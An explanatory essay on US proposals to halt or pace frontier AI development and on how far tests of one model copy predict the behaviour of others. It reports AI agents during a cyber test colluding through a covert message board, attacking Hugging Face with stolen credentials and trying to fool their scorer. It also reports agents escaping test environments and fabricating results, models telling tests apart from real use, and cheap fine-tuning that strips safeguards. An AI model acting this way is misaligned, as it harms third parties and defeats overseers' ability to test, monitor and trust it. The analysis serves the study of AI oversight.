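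Casar has promised that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", but Reason, a libertarian magazine, has found a conflict between that promise and the bill's wording. If today's best models have a listed trait, a company could break the law by possessing their weights. The pause would let these models keep running, but the precursor ban could require their owners to give them up. The sponsors could fix this by exempting models already on sale or by setting a measurable level for each trait. As written, the bill would give prosecutors a lot of discretion over which companies to treat as criminals.

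The sponsors' case does not depend on those six traits. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all admitted that their models had accessed outside computers without authorisation during tests. Sanders told reporters that it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders build even more advanced products if they acknowledge they are losing control. Some AI company employees agree with him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path.

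Both versions of the bill are in committee. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and the next day Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, an original sponsor, called on the party to put a pause and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one. They would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto.

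Casar seems to know this, and in an interview released on 11 November he proposed a "skinny bill" targeting only recursive self-improvement (AI models building more capable successors, which then do the same). He thought some Republicans might support it. This bill would probably be easier to pass, but the sponsors have yet to say exactly what it would forbid. According to Reason, the full bill uses the term once and never defines it.

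Sanders has also tried a more indirect approach, drafting the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in March 2026 (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, 2026). It would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. Since the same buildings can house training and inference, the moratorium would limit copies of existing models as much as new ones. It might also be more popular. Landes writes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that voters approved about 33 of roughly 45 local measures on data centres in November, though mostly out of concern about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

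### The case for pacing

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Amodei linked to it and used its title for his own plan.

He uses "pacing" to mean letting training and technical progress continue at a rate that gives developers time to make each model safe and outsiders time to confirm that they have. Two developments changed his mind about speed. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, and progress had accelerated sharply since about the summer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later provided some support for this. It estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Well-specified tasks are only part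 of research, so the estimate doesn't show that AI can run the whole process.

The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents, without being asked, attacked computers unrelated to their task. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation to support this forecast, but he is right that the modest damage in July is weak evidence of what a more capable group could do.

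His September plan has three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, democratic governments and companies would agree on common standards and limits on speed, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately. The second is harder for companies to take alone, and he notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even for good reasons.

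On 30 November 2026, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles.

1. **Risk assessment requirements.** Developers would have to assess the dangers of models they release commercially. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, already has some requirements of this kind, and Anthropic has long supported them.
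2. **Testing and auditing.** A developer's own assurances would no longer be enough. Amodei had already called for mandatory testing in July.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts, such as METR's, would have ongoing access much like an employee's. In September Amodei wrote that they should check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training methods as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
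4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** The aim is to prevent models from improving their successors without human guidance. Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for such research, Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government would help slow the overall advance of the most capable models, so that safety work can keep up.

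The first three principles would mostly give outsiders information. Only the last two directly limit what a developer may do, and they are the hardest to write into law because someone has to decide what pace is too fast.

Amodei thinks a federal law should generally set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that companies that comply should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agrees with both points.

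Two bipartisan bills address some of the same issues. The FRONTIER Act, from Democrat Lori Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models, though such a requirement can do little about published or stolen weights.

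Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They wrote that AI development must preserve individual freedom and humanity's control over its future. Lotz reports that they proposed shared safety standards for increasingly powerful models and, more unusually, limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

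Amodei would limit how fast models improve, while Altman and Brockman would also limit how capable they may become. A cap on capability resembles the permanent ban in the Sanders bill, but theirs would start above the human level, where the bill sets its ban, and could rise. Their cap also requires a good way to measure intelligence greater than that of the people measuring it. This is easy for a single skill such as chess, because a computer can play other computers. It is much less clear how regulators would know that a model had reached the cap in political or scientific judgement.

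### Where halting and pacing part

Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable". He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, values its benefits, and believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever lost that belief.

He is confident because he thinks the risk depends on how carefully a company trains a model, how well researchers can see what happens inside it, and whether the company holds it back when something looks wrong. He thinks people can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. He also believes a careful company can raise standards elsewhere, because rivals copy practices that attract good recruits. He calls this a "race to the top".

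Mowshowitz calls this "the operational excellence theory of alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz accepts that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the practical problems with today's systems. But he thinks even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require. He also argues that a company that races to the frontier to set a good example encourages others to race. Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also accelerates the field.

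The good record of safeguards on current models is limited evidence in this dispute because both sides would expect it. Amodei would expect a good record because he thinks careful engineering works. MIRI would expect a similar one because it thinks a model with strange goals but limited abilities can't do much harm, and its developers can correct it afterwards. Their predictions differ mainly about models that nobody has built yet.

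Embedded evaluators would not resolve this either. They could verify that a company followed its safety procedures, which is valuable because outsiders currently have to take much of that on trust. But showing that the procedures produce a model with the intended goals would require a reliable way to check a model's goals, and Yudkowsky and Soares see the lack of such a method as the whole problem.

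Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. This is also an argument for a halt, because researchers could spend that time, and perhaps longer, studying existing models without training new ones. Amodei's best reply is that some problems appear only in more capable models, so researchers would eventually run out of things to learn from the old ones. By his own account, though, they are still far from that point.

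The hardest case is a developer that has used its extra two years and still can't tell whether its next model is safe. Supporters of a halt would keep waiting, possibly for decades. Supporters of pacing would have to either keep training, and take the risk that pacing was meant to avoid, or stop, and in effect support a halt. The disagreement is very large unless alignment research goes well in the meantime, in which case it is smaller than it looks.

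Whether a halt is feasible depends partly on trust. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were also pausing. A month later Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on a similar condition. Each company could sincerely prefer that everyone stop but keep training because it can't confirm that the others have stopped.

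Supporters of a halt conclude from this that they need a treaty with inspections. Amodei considers a full halt infeasible, but countries could also cheat on the coordinated limits he wants on the pace of development. A halt might be easier to verify, because an inspector could more easily see that a huge cluster isn't training at all than judge whether its owner is making progress too quickly. But a country that secretly kept training would gain more if everyone else had stopped completely. Proposals to make verification more practical include chips that can run models but not train them, and a halt that begins only when models reach a set capability.

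### The case against mandatory limits

Trump has framed the matter as a race, telling the United Nations General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States leads China "by a lot" and will keep its lead. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so when he says his government will encourage it, he may not mean the systems Sanders wants to ban.

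The argument from competition is strongest against a halt by the United States alone. American companies would keep their current models while developers elsewhere trained better ones and sold them to the Americans' customers. China's Kimi K3 is already close behind, so the American lead could disappear fairly quickly. The United States would then have less influence over how anyone builds AI, and the world's most capable model would be in another country, possibly under the control of an authoritarian government.

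Casar acknowledges that people in the technology industry and elsewhere object to a domestic pause without an international agreement. His bill would direct the government to seek an agreement and to use export controls against countries that build superintelligence. But the pause would start before any agreement was reached, and it would not bind China.

Amodei shares much of the administration's concern about China, but thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. According to Mowshowitz, he instead supports slowing China down through three bills, known as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. If the American lead is as large as Trump says, the country seems able to accept at least a modest delay. MIRI objects more fundamentally that winning a race to build a system is only worthwhile if the winner can control it.

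China's government has agreed to talk about safety but not to slow down. After President Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", neither of which limits training. The Chinese statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel.

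He wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States continues to withhold advanced chips, and he assures American readers that pacing would not sacrifice their country's lead. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that his plan is meant to keep them behind. They might still accept limits to address dangers that threaten both countries, such as loss of control, but they have little reason to accept a limit on the pace of development that preserves the American lead.

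A second argument against limits is that they would delay AI's benefits. Amodei himself thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If he is right about the cures, even a one-year delay would lead to many deaths. The number would depend on how much medical research existing models can do, since most proposals for a halt would leave them in use. Casar also hopes that AI will bring medical breakthroughs, and says his bill would not pause all AI systems.

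Some critics also suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. The companies now asking for limits are the ones already ahead. A firm with billions of dollars in revenue can easily pay for audits and embedded evaluators, but a new rival may not be able to, and limiting the pace of development tends to keep firms in their current positions. Amodei mentions that people accuse Anthropic of this, but he also writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is unlikely to reassure them.

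The accusation deserves attention when lawmakers write the details. Still, some of Amodei's proposals would be odd for a company seeking protection. He would exempt less capable models from mandatory testing, leave companies liable in court even if they comply, and allow states to pass stricter laws. Anthropic has also delayed training its own next model until at least January. A company can benefit from a good rule, so its motives are a reason to examine the rule closely rather than to reject it.

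The administration's alternative is mostly voluntary. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and rules out mandatory licences before a model's release, though it includes national security measures. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an order Trump signed in June 2026 lets developers share frontier models with the government before release but doesn't require it.

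On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press. Amodei sees similarities with his embedded evaluators. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

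One advantage of voluntary measures is speed. OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed training for safety reasons this autumn without any law requiring it, while the Sanders bill is still in committee. A company can also revise a promise when it learns something new, but a statute with an outdated threshold may stay in force for years.

But a company can end a voluntary pause as easily as it began one, and both firms admit that slowing down hurts them commercially. Casar says that letting companies set the rules according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The pressure to resume will be greatest when a rival is about to pull ahead, which is also when a rushed model would be most dangerous. Sanders's office complained in early September that AI companies had taken no meaningful steps to halt, despite promising to do so if their technology became hard to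 control. The later delays partly address that complaint, but the companies still decide when it is safe to continue.

The administration has not relied entirely on goodwill. In June it briefly required an export licence for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, but officials acted only after a partner had reported a specific danger in a finished model. Supporters of a halt or of pacing want the government to be able to act before a developer starts training a model.

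## How predictable copies of a tested model are

Most proposals for a halt on training would let people keep running existing models, in as many copies as their chips can run. Treating copying and training differently makes sense if another copy of a tested model is much more predictable than a newly trained one.

For exact copies, the argument is simple. Given some text, a language model's weights determine a probability for every possible next token, and the surrounding software picks one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

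P(answer) = P(token 1 | input) × P(token 2 | input, token 1) × P(token 3 | input, tokens 1 and 2) × …

Two copies with the same weights, input and settings give every possible answer the same probability, apart from small rounding differences. A developer therefore learns no more from testing 1,000 copies once each than from testing one copy 1,000 times. By contrast, an employer who has interviewed one engineer knows very little about the next.

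The argument says nothing about a model with different weights, and it does not promise that any two runs will match.

### Why two runs differ

Most of the variation in a model's answers to the same question is deliberate. The software normally picks each token at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero it always takes the most likely token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

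The same model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers gave an open-weight Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

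The cause is rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the researchers forced the additions into a fixed order, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the system was slower. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26 to produce 1,000 short answers.

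*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random choices, removes the deliberate variation but not the rounding differences. These differences are usually small. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of chip and found that they barely affect tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matter for tokens with a probability between about 0.2 and 0.8, where the model could easily have chosen either that token or a different one.

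Small differences can still add up, because one changed token alters the input for everything after it. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments by Atil and colleagues in which a model's accuracy on the same tests varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. A developer therefore learns little from running a safety test once and has to repeat it to estimate how often the model fails.

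### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting that equal to 5% gives a p of about 0.0003. With any higher rate, a series of 10,000 tests would turn up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails in fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean runs.)

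This still allows up to about 300 failures in a million runs. The developer in the worked example could run about 77,000 copies at 100 tokens a second each, enough to finish a million tasks in about 22 minutes if a typical task takes 10,000 tokens. Three hundred failures in that time would hardly matter if they were badly formatted spreadsheets, but they would matter if they were attempts to break into other people's computers. The developer would need 3 million clean runs to show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

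The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. If the model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 1,000 real requests but none of the tests, it will pass every test and still fail about 1,000 times in a million runs, more than three times the calculated maximum. Repeating the same tests would not reveal the problem. A developer that runs 100 prompts 100 times each learns mostly about those 100 prompts. If the prompt alone determines whether the model fails, those runs count as only 100 clean tests, which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3%.

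Bengio and colleagues also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Copies of such a model would still behave alike because their weights are identical, but they would all behave well in tests and badly in real use. The tests would be an especially unrepresentative sample, because the difference between tests and real use is itself what changes the behaviour, so ten million more tests that the model can recognise would add almost no information about real use.

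Developers can use a small number of tests to forecast rare failures across many more queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a way to estimate the probability that a model responds to each query with a particular harmful behaviour, even if that probability is far too low for the behaviour to show up in a normal test. The highest probabilities in a sample rise predictably as the number of queries grows, and the researchers used this pattern to forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The forecasts apply to more queries of the same kind, so they don't cover kinds of request that nobody thought to include.

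**Shared flaws.** Copies with identical weights also have the same weaknesses. Someone who finds a message that fools one copy can send it to all 77,000, whereas a fraudster who tricks one bank clerk has to start again with the next. An average of 300 failures per million runs could therefore be spread evenly over time, or there could be almost none for months and then thousands in an afternoon. Having one copy check another's work is also less useful, since both may miss the same mistake.

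But once the developer of a closed model understands a flaw in one copy, it understands the flaw in all of them. It can then filter the dangerous input or replace the model everywhere on the same day, which nobody can do for a workforce of 77,000 people.

### Same weights, different behaviour

Real users rarely give a model the same input that its testers did. A company that builds a product on a model writes its own instructions, which the model receives before every request. The company may also connect the model to email, a bank account or a code library. With the right tools, a model can carry out a harmful action that it could otherwise only describe. Some products also keep notes from earlier sessions and feed them back to the model, so after six months two copies with identical weights may be working from very different notes that no tester has seen.

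The software around a model can greatly affect how well it performs. The ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve completely. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two scores, both published on the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that passes information to the model and carries out its actions) and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long inputs.

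Anyone who saw only the first score would have badly underestimated the model. The same could happen in a test of dangerous abilities if an evaluator uses a basic harness and a determined attacker later builds a better one. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing with the best software available, but they can't test with software written after the test.

The computers that run a model can also malfunction. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes bugs that had made its Claude models worse for some users over the previous weeks. One sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of job, affecting 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third interfered with the step that picks out the most likely tokens. None of the bugs changed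 the models' weights. Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic could fix its own servers, but once a model's weights are public, many companies run it, each with its own software. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) notes that identical open-weight models have performed differently across providers. Possible reasons include how each provider formats the input and whether it stores the weights with fewer digits to save memory. A model with rounded weights is no longer an exact copy, and users may not know that the weights were rounded.

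A copy of a tested model is still more predictable than a new model. A developer can keep the weights fixed, change the instructions, tools and harness one at a time, and observe the effects. But safety tests examine a model in a particular setup, so a good result with one set of tools is only partial evidence that the model will be safe with another.

### How cheaply training removes safeguards

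Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights, and removing safeguards this way costs very little. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who removed the safety training from the largest version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. According to Gomes, the UK AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples and a matter of minutes could be enough to remove safeguards. The institute also judged existing techniques for making safeguards tamper-resistant inadequate.

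The dollar figure is old and comes from a much smaller model than today's best, but the computing required is tiny for a model of any size. Training the hypothetical 1-trillion-parameter model on another 100,000 tokens would take 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or one 200-millionth of the computing used in its original training. The main expense would be renting enough chips to hold the weights.

Changes this small can also easily fall outside regulation. Under European Commission guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant. Gomes points out that removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant, so the rules may not cover the changes that matter most for safety.

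Toh and Jain conclude that an evaluation of the original doesn't carry over to modified copies, which is true of tests of conduct. If a model refused all 10,000 dangerous requests in a test, that record doesn't help predict the behaviour of a copy that somebody has trained to comply. Tests of ability carry over better. A developer that measures what its model can do with the safeguards switched off has a reasonable idea of what a stolen copy without safeguards could do initially. After that, the new owner may train it on specialised data or build better tools for it, making the old results less and less relevant.

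### The attack on Hugging Face

So far the copies have worked separately. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered what could happen when they didn't.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an AI agent (a model that acts on its own with software tools) has to use a known software flaw to break into a system. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), this was routine testing to measure the underlying cyber abilities of an internal research model. OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate the incident, which they describe in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

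OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. An estimated 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, though its designers hadn't meant them to be. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. From 8 to 13 July, about 1,200 agents used this store to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the automated scorer worked.

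Most of the agents in the attack were copies of one model. METR estimates that about 95% ran the internal research model and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but it can't rule out that a few ran something else. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also says that the research model primarily drove the attack, and describes that model as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

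The agents behaved similarly. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. Many acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether the attack was ethical. METR found one agent that refused to take part for that reason. Another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

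In one sense, the argument from identical weights predicts this. Copies of the same model, given similar tasks and the same message board, mostly did the same thing. If OpenAI had shown a single copy a message board where many other agents were attacking a company, that copy would probably have joined in. The attack was a surprise because nobody had tested the model with that input.

The agents also made the same mistake. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the secret codes that proved success on each task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the codes, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, and they could have received full marks by handing in the codes. People can make the same mistake as each other too, but copies of one model reading the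 same paper are especially prone to it.

A test of a single copy could not have revealed how much the group could do. METR thinks the agents reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, purely to give the others information. For example, they set up scripts that would report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, which would be pointless for an agent working alone. Agents also seemed to understand very cryptic messages immediately, and METR suggests they may have had a shared context because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

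However, the group was not very effective. Its members argued, overwrote each other's work and acted on bad predictions, and METR found no sign that they achieved their main goal of reliably fooling the scorer.

Copies of every model can't be expected to behave this way. OpenAI had trained the research model "to advance persistence and multiagent collaboration, among other capabilities", according to a passage of its report quoted by CyberScoop. OpenAI had also switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's usual filters against cyberattacks for the test. METR didn't investigate whether those filters would have prevented the attack, but thinks they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The public uses GPT-5.6 Sol with the same weights, but with the filters on.

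### What earlier tests had shown

Models had shown the individual behaviour before. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR had also documented 44 cases of misconduct by leading companies' agents, which included escaping from test environments, fabricating results and doing things their users didn't want.

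There had also been signs of agents forming groups. OpenAI has said its agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June one agent gained administrator control of the shared software store, and its transcript shows it had found other agents exchanging tips there. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI paused some evaluations, investigated, wiped the store and approved a restart on 7 July. By the following evening the agents were exchanging messages again.

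Tests and training had therefore shown that single agents would break rules to complete a task, and that they would talk to each other if they could. Nobody had measured what several hundred of them would do together. The obvious follow-up would be to give isolated copies the same tasks and compare the results, but METR couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and cut off its own researchers' access (OpenAI, 2026).

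Testing groups of agents as thoroughly as single agents would take many more runs. The calculation for 10,000 clean runs assumes that the runs are independent, but runs in which agents read each other's messages are not. If a developer divides the same 10,000 runs into ten groups of 1,000 communicating agents, it has only ten independent tests. If all ten are clean, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of such groups fail. Lowering that bound to 3 in 10,000 would take 10,000 groups, or 10 million runs. Testing smaller groups would take fewer runs, but a group of ten may not behave like a group of 1,000.

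Developers can instead try to keep the copies apart, which would make the results for single copies relevant again. OpenAI intended to do that in July, but the agents got around the separation through a tool they needed for their work. Many customers also want agents that cooperate, because teams of them are useful for large projects, including AI research.

That leaves monitoring, which probably needs AI because there is so much text to read. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. Some of the attacking agents had been running the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they were not confident that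 they would have noticed if it had lied.

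## Why a newly trained model can behave unexpectedly

A developer can test one exact copy of a model to learn how the others will behave in the same setup. Before training a new model, the developer can only forecast its properties, and these forecasts are good for some properties and poor for others.

### What scaling laws can forecast

The most reliable forecast is of prediction error, or how badly a model guesses the next token. To measure it, researchers give the model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

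L = −(average of ln P(correct token))

A model that was always certain and right would score 0. One that gave every correct token a 50% chance would score 0.69. As developers use more training compute, L falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. A simple version is:

L = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and researchers estimate the other three numbers from smaller training runs. L₀ is the error that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can always predict a writer's next word. The rest is the reducible error.

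If b is 0.05, for example, ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. A hundred times as much compute cuts it by 21%, and halving it takes about a million times as much.

The curve can hold over a very wide range. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes accurately predicting GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, but found other abilities hard to predict. In one test, called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on this test as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

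Prediction error is an average over all kinds of text, so it can barely change even when a particular skill improves a lot. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some skill, and a larger model goes from giving the right token a 10% chance to being nearly certain of it. The error on those tokens falls from 2.3 to almost 0, but the overall average falls by only 0.00023. That drop would be too small to notice on a graph, whether the skill was long division or breaking into networks.

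The curve is even less useful for forecasting a model's behavior. Developers shape behavior largely in post-training, where they often reward the model for finishing tasks rather than for predicting text. Two models with the same prediction error could respond very differently to an instruction not to access someone else's computer.

### The dispute over sudden abilities

In 2022 Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic drew attention to this gap in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. One of their examples was three-digit addition in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a model with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

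The same year, Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it is present in larger models but not in smaller ones, and argued that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 reply by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. If an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only when all ten are right, a model that gets each token right with probability p scores p¹⁰. As p rises steadily from 0.8 to 0.9 to 0.99, the score jumps from 11% to 35% to 90%. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic with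 partial credit turned the jump into a smooth rise.

This was a strong reply to the idea that something mysterious happens inside a model at a certain size. It is less reassuring about danger, because many dangerous acts are all-or-nothing. An attacker gains little from software that gets 90% of the way to breaking into a bank. Evaluators also have to know which skill to track with partial credit before that skill matters.

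More recent work has narrowed the disagreement but hasn't made forecasts reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed attempts to predict scores on practical tasks and found that performance followed a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained small models repeatedly with different random seeds, which set things like the starting weights. On some tasks the finished models fell into two groups, one that had learned the skill and one that hadn't. Making the models larger changed the odds that they would learn it. A developer that trains only one frontier model may therefore see a sudden jump in performance where the average over many runs would have risen gradually.

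Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrongly predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute spent five months building. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

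Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error made the test easier by giving the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The error may explain part of the failed forecast, but not why one generation failed every time and the next two almost never did.

Schaeffer and colleagues' arithmetic might explain the result that surprised AISI. If a break-in takes 50 steps and one failure ends the attempt, a model that completes each step 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.5% of attempts, and one that completes each step 99.9% of the time succeeds in about 95%. Gradual improvement could therefore have produced the result, though it would still have surprised the owner of a real network.

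### Why training leaves conduct open

As MIRI argues in its case for a halt, training does not distinguish between two goals that lead to the same high-scoring behaviour. The difference appears only in situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it had to reach a coin at the far right end of each level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran straight past it to the end of the level. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward in training. The agent still ran and jumped competently, and such competent pursuit of the wrong goal would be worrying in a more powerful system.

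Random choices during training can determine which rule a model learns. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, 100 times on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They changed only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added layer. On an ordinary test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But on a harder test, with pairs like "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first doesn't imply the second, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%.

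The 100 retrained models did not all score the same on the harder set, even though they shared the same data and starting model. Exact copies of any one of them would have had identical scores, apart from small rounding differences. This is about the cleanest comparison available, although BERT is tiny and old, and no developer can afford to train a frontier model 100 times to repeat the experiment.

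### Emergent misalignment

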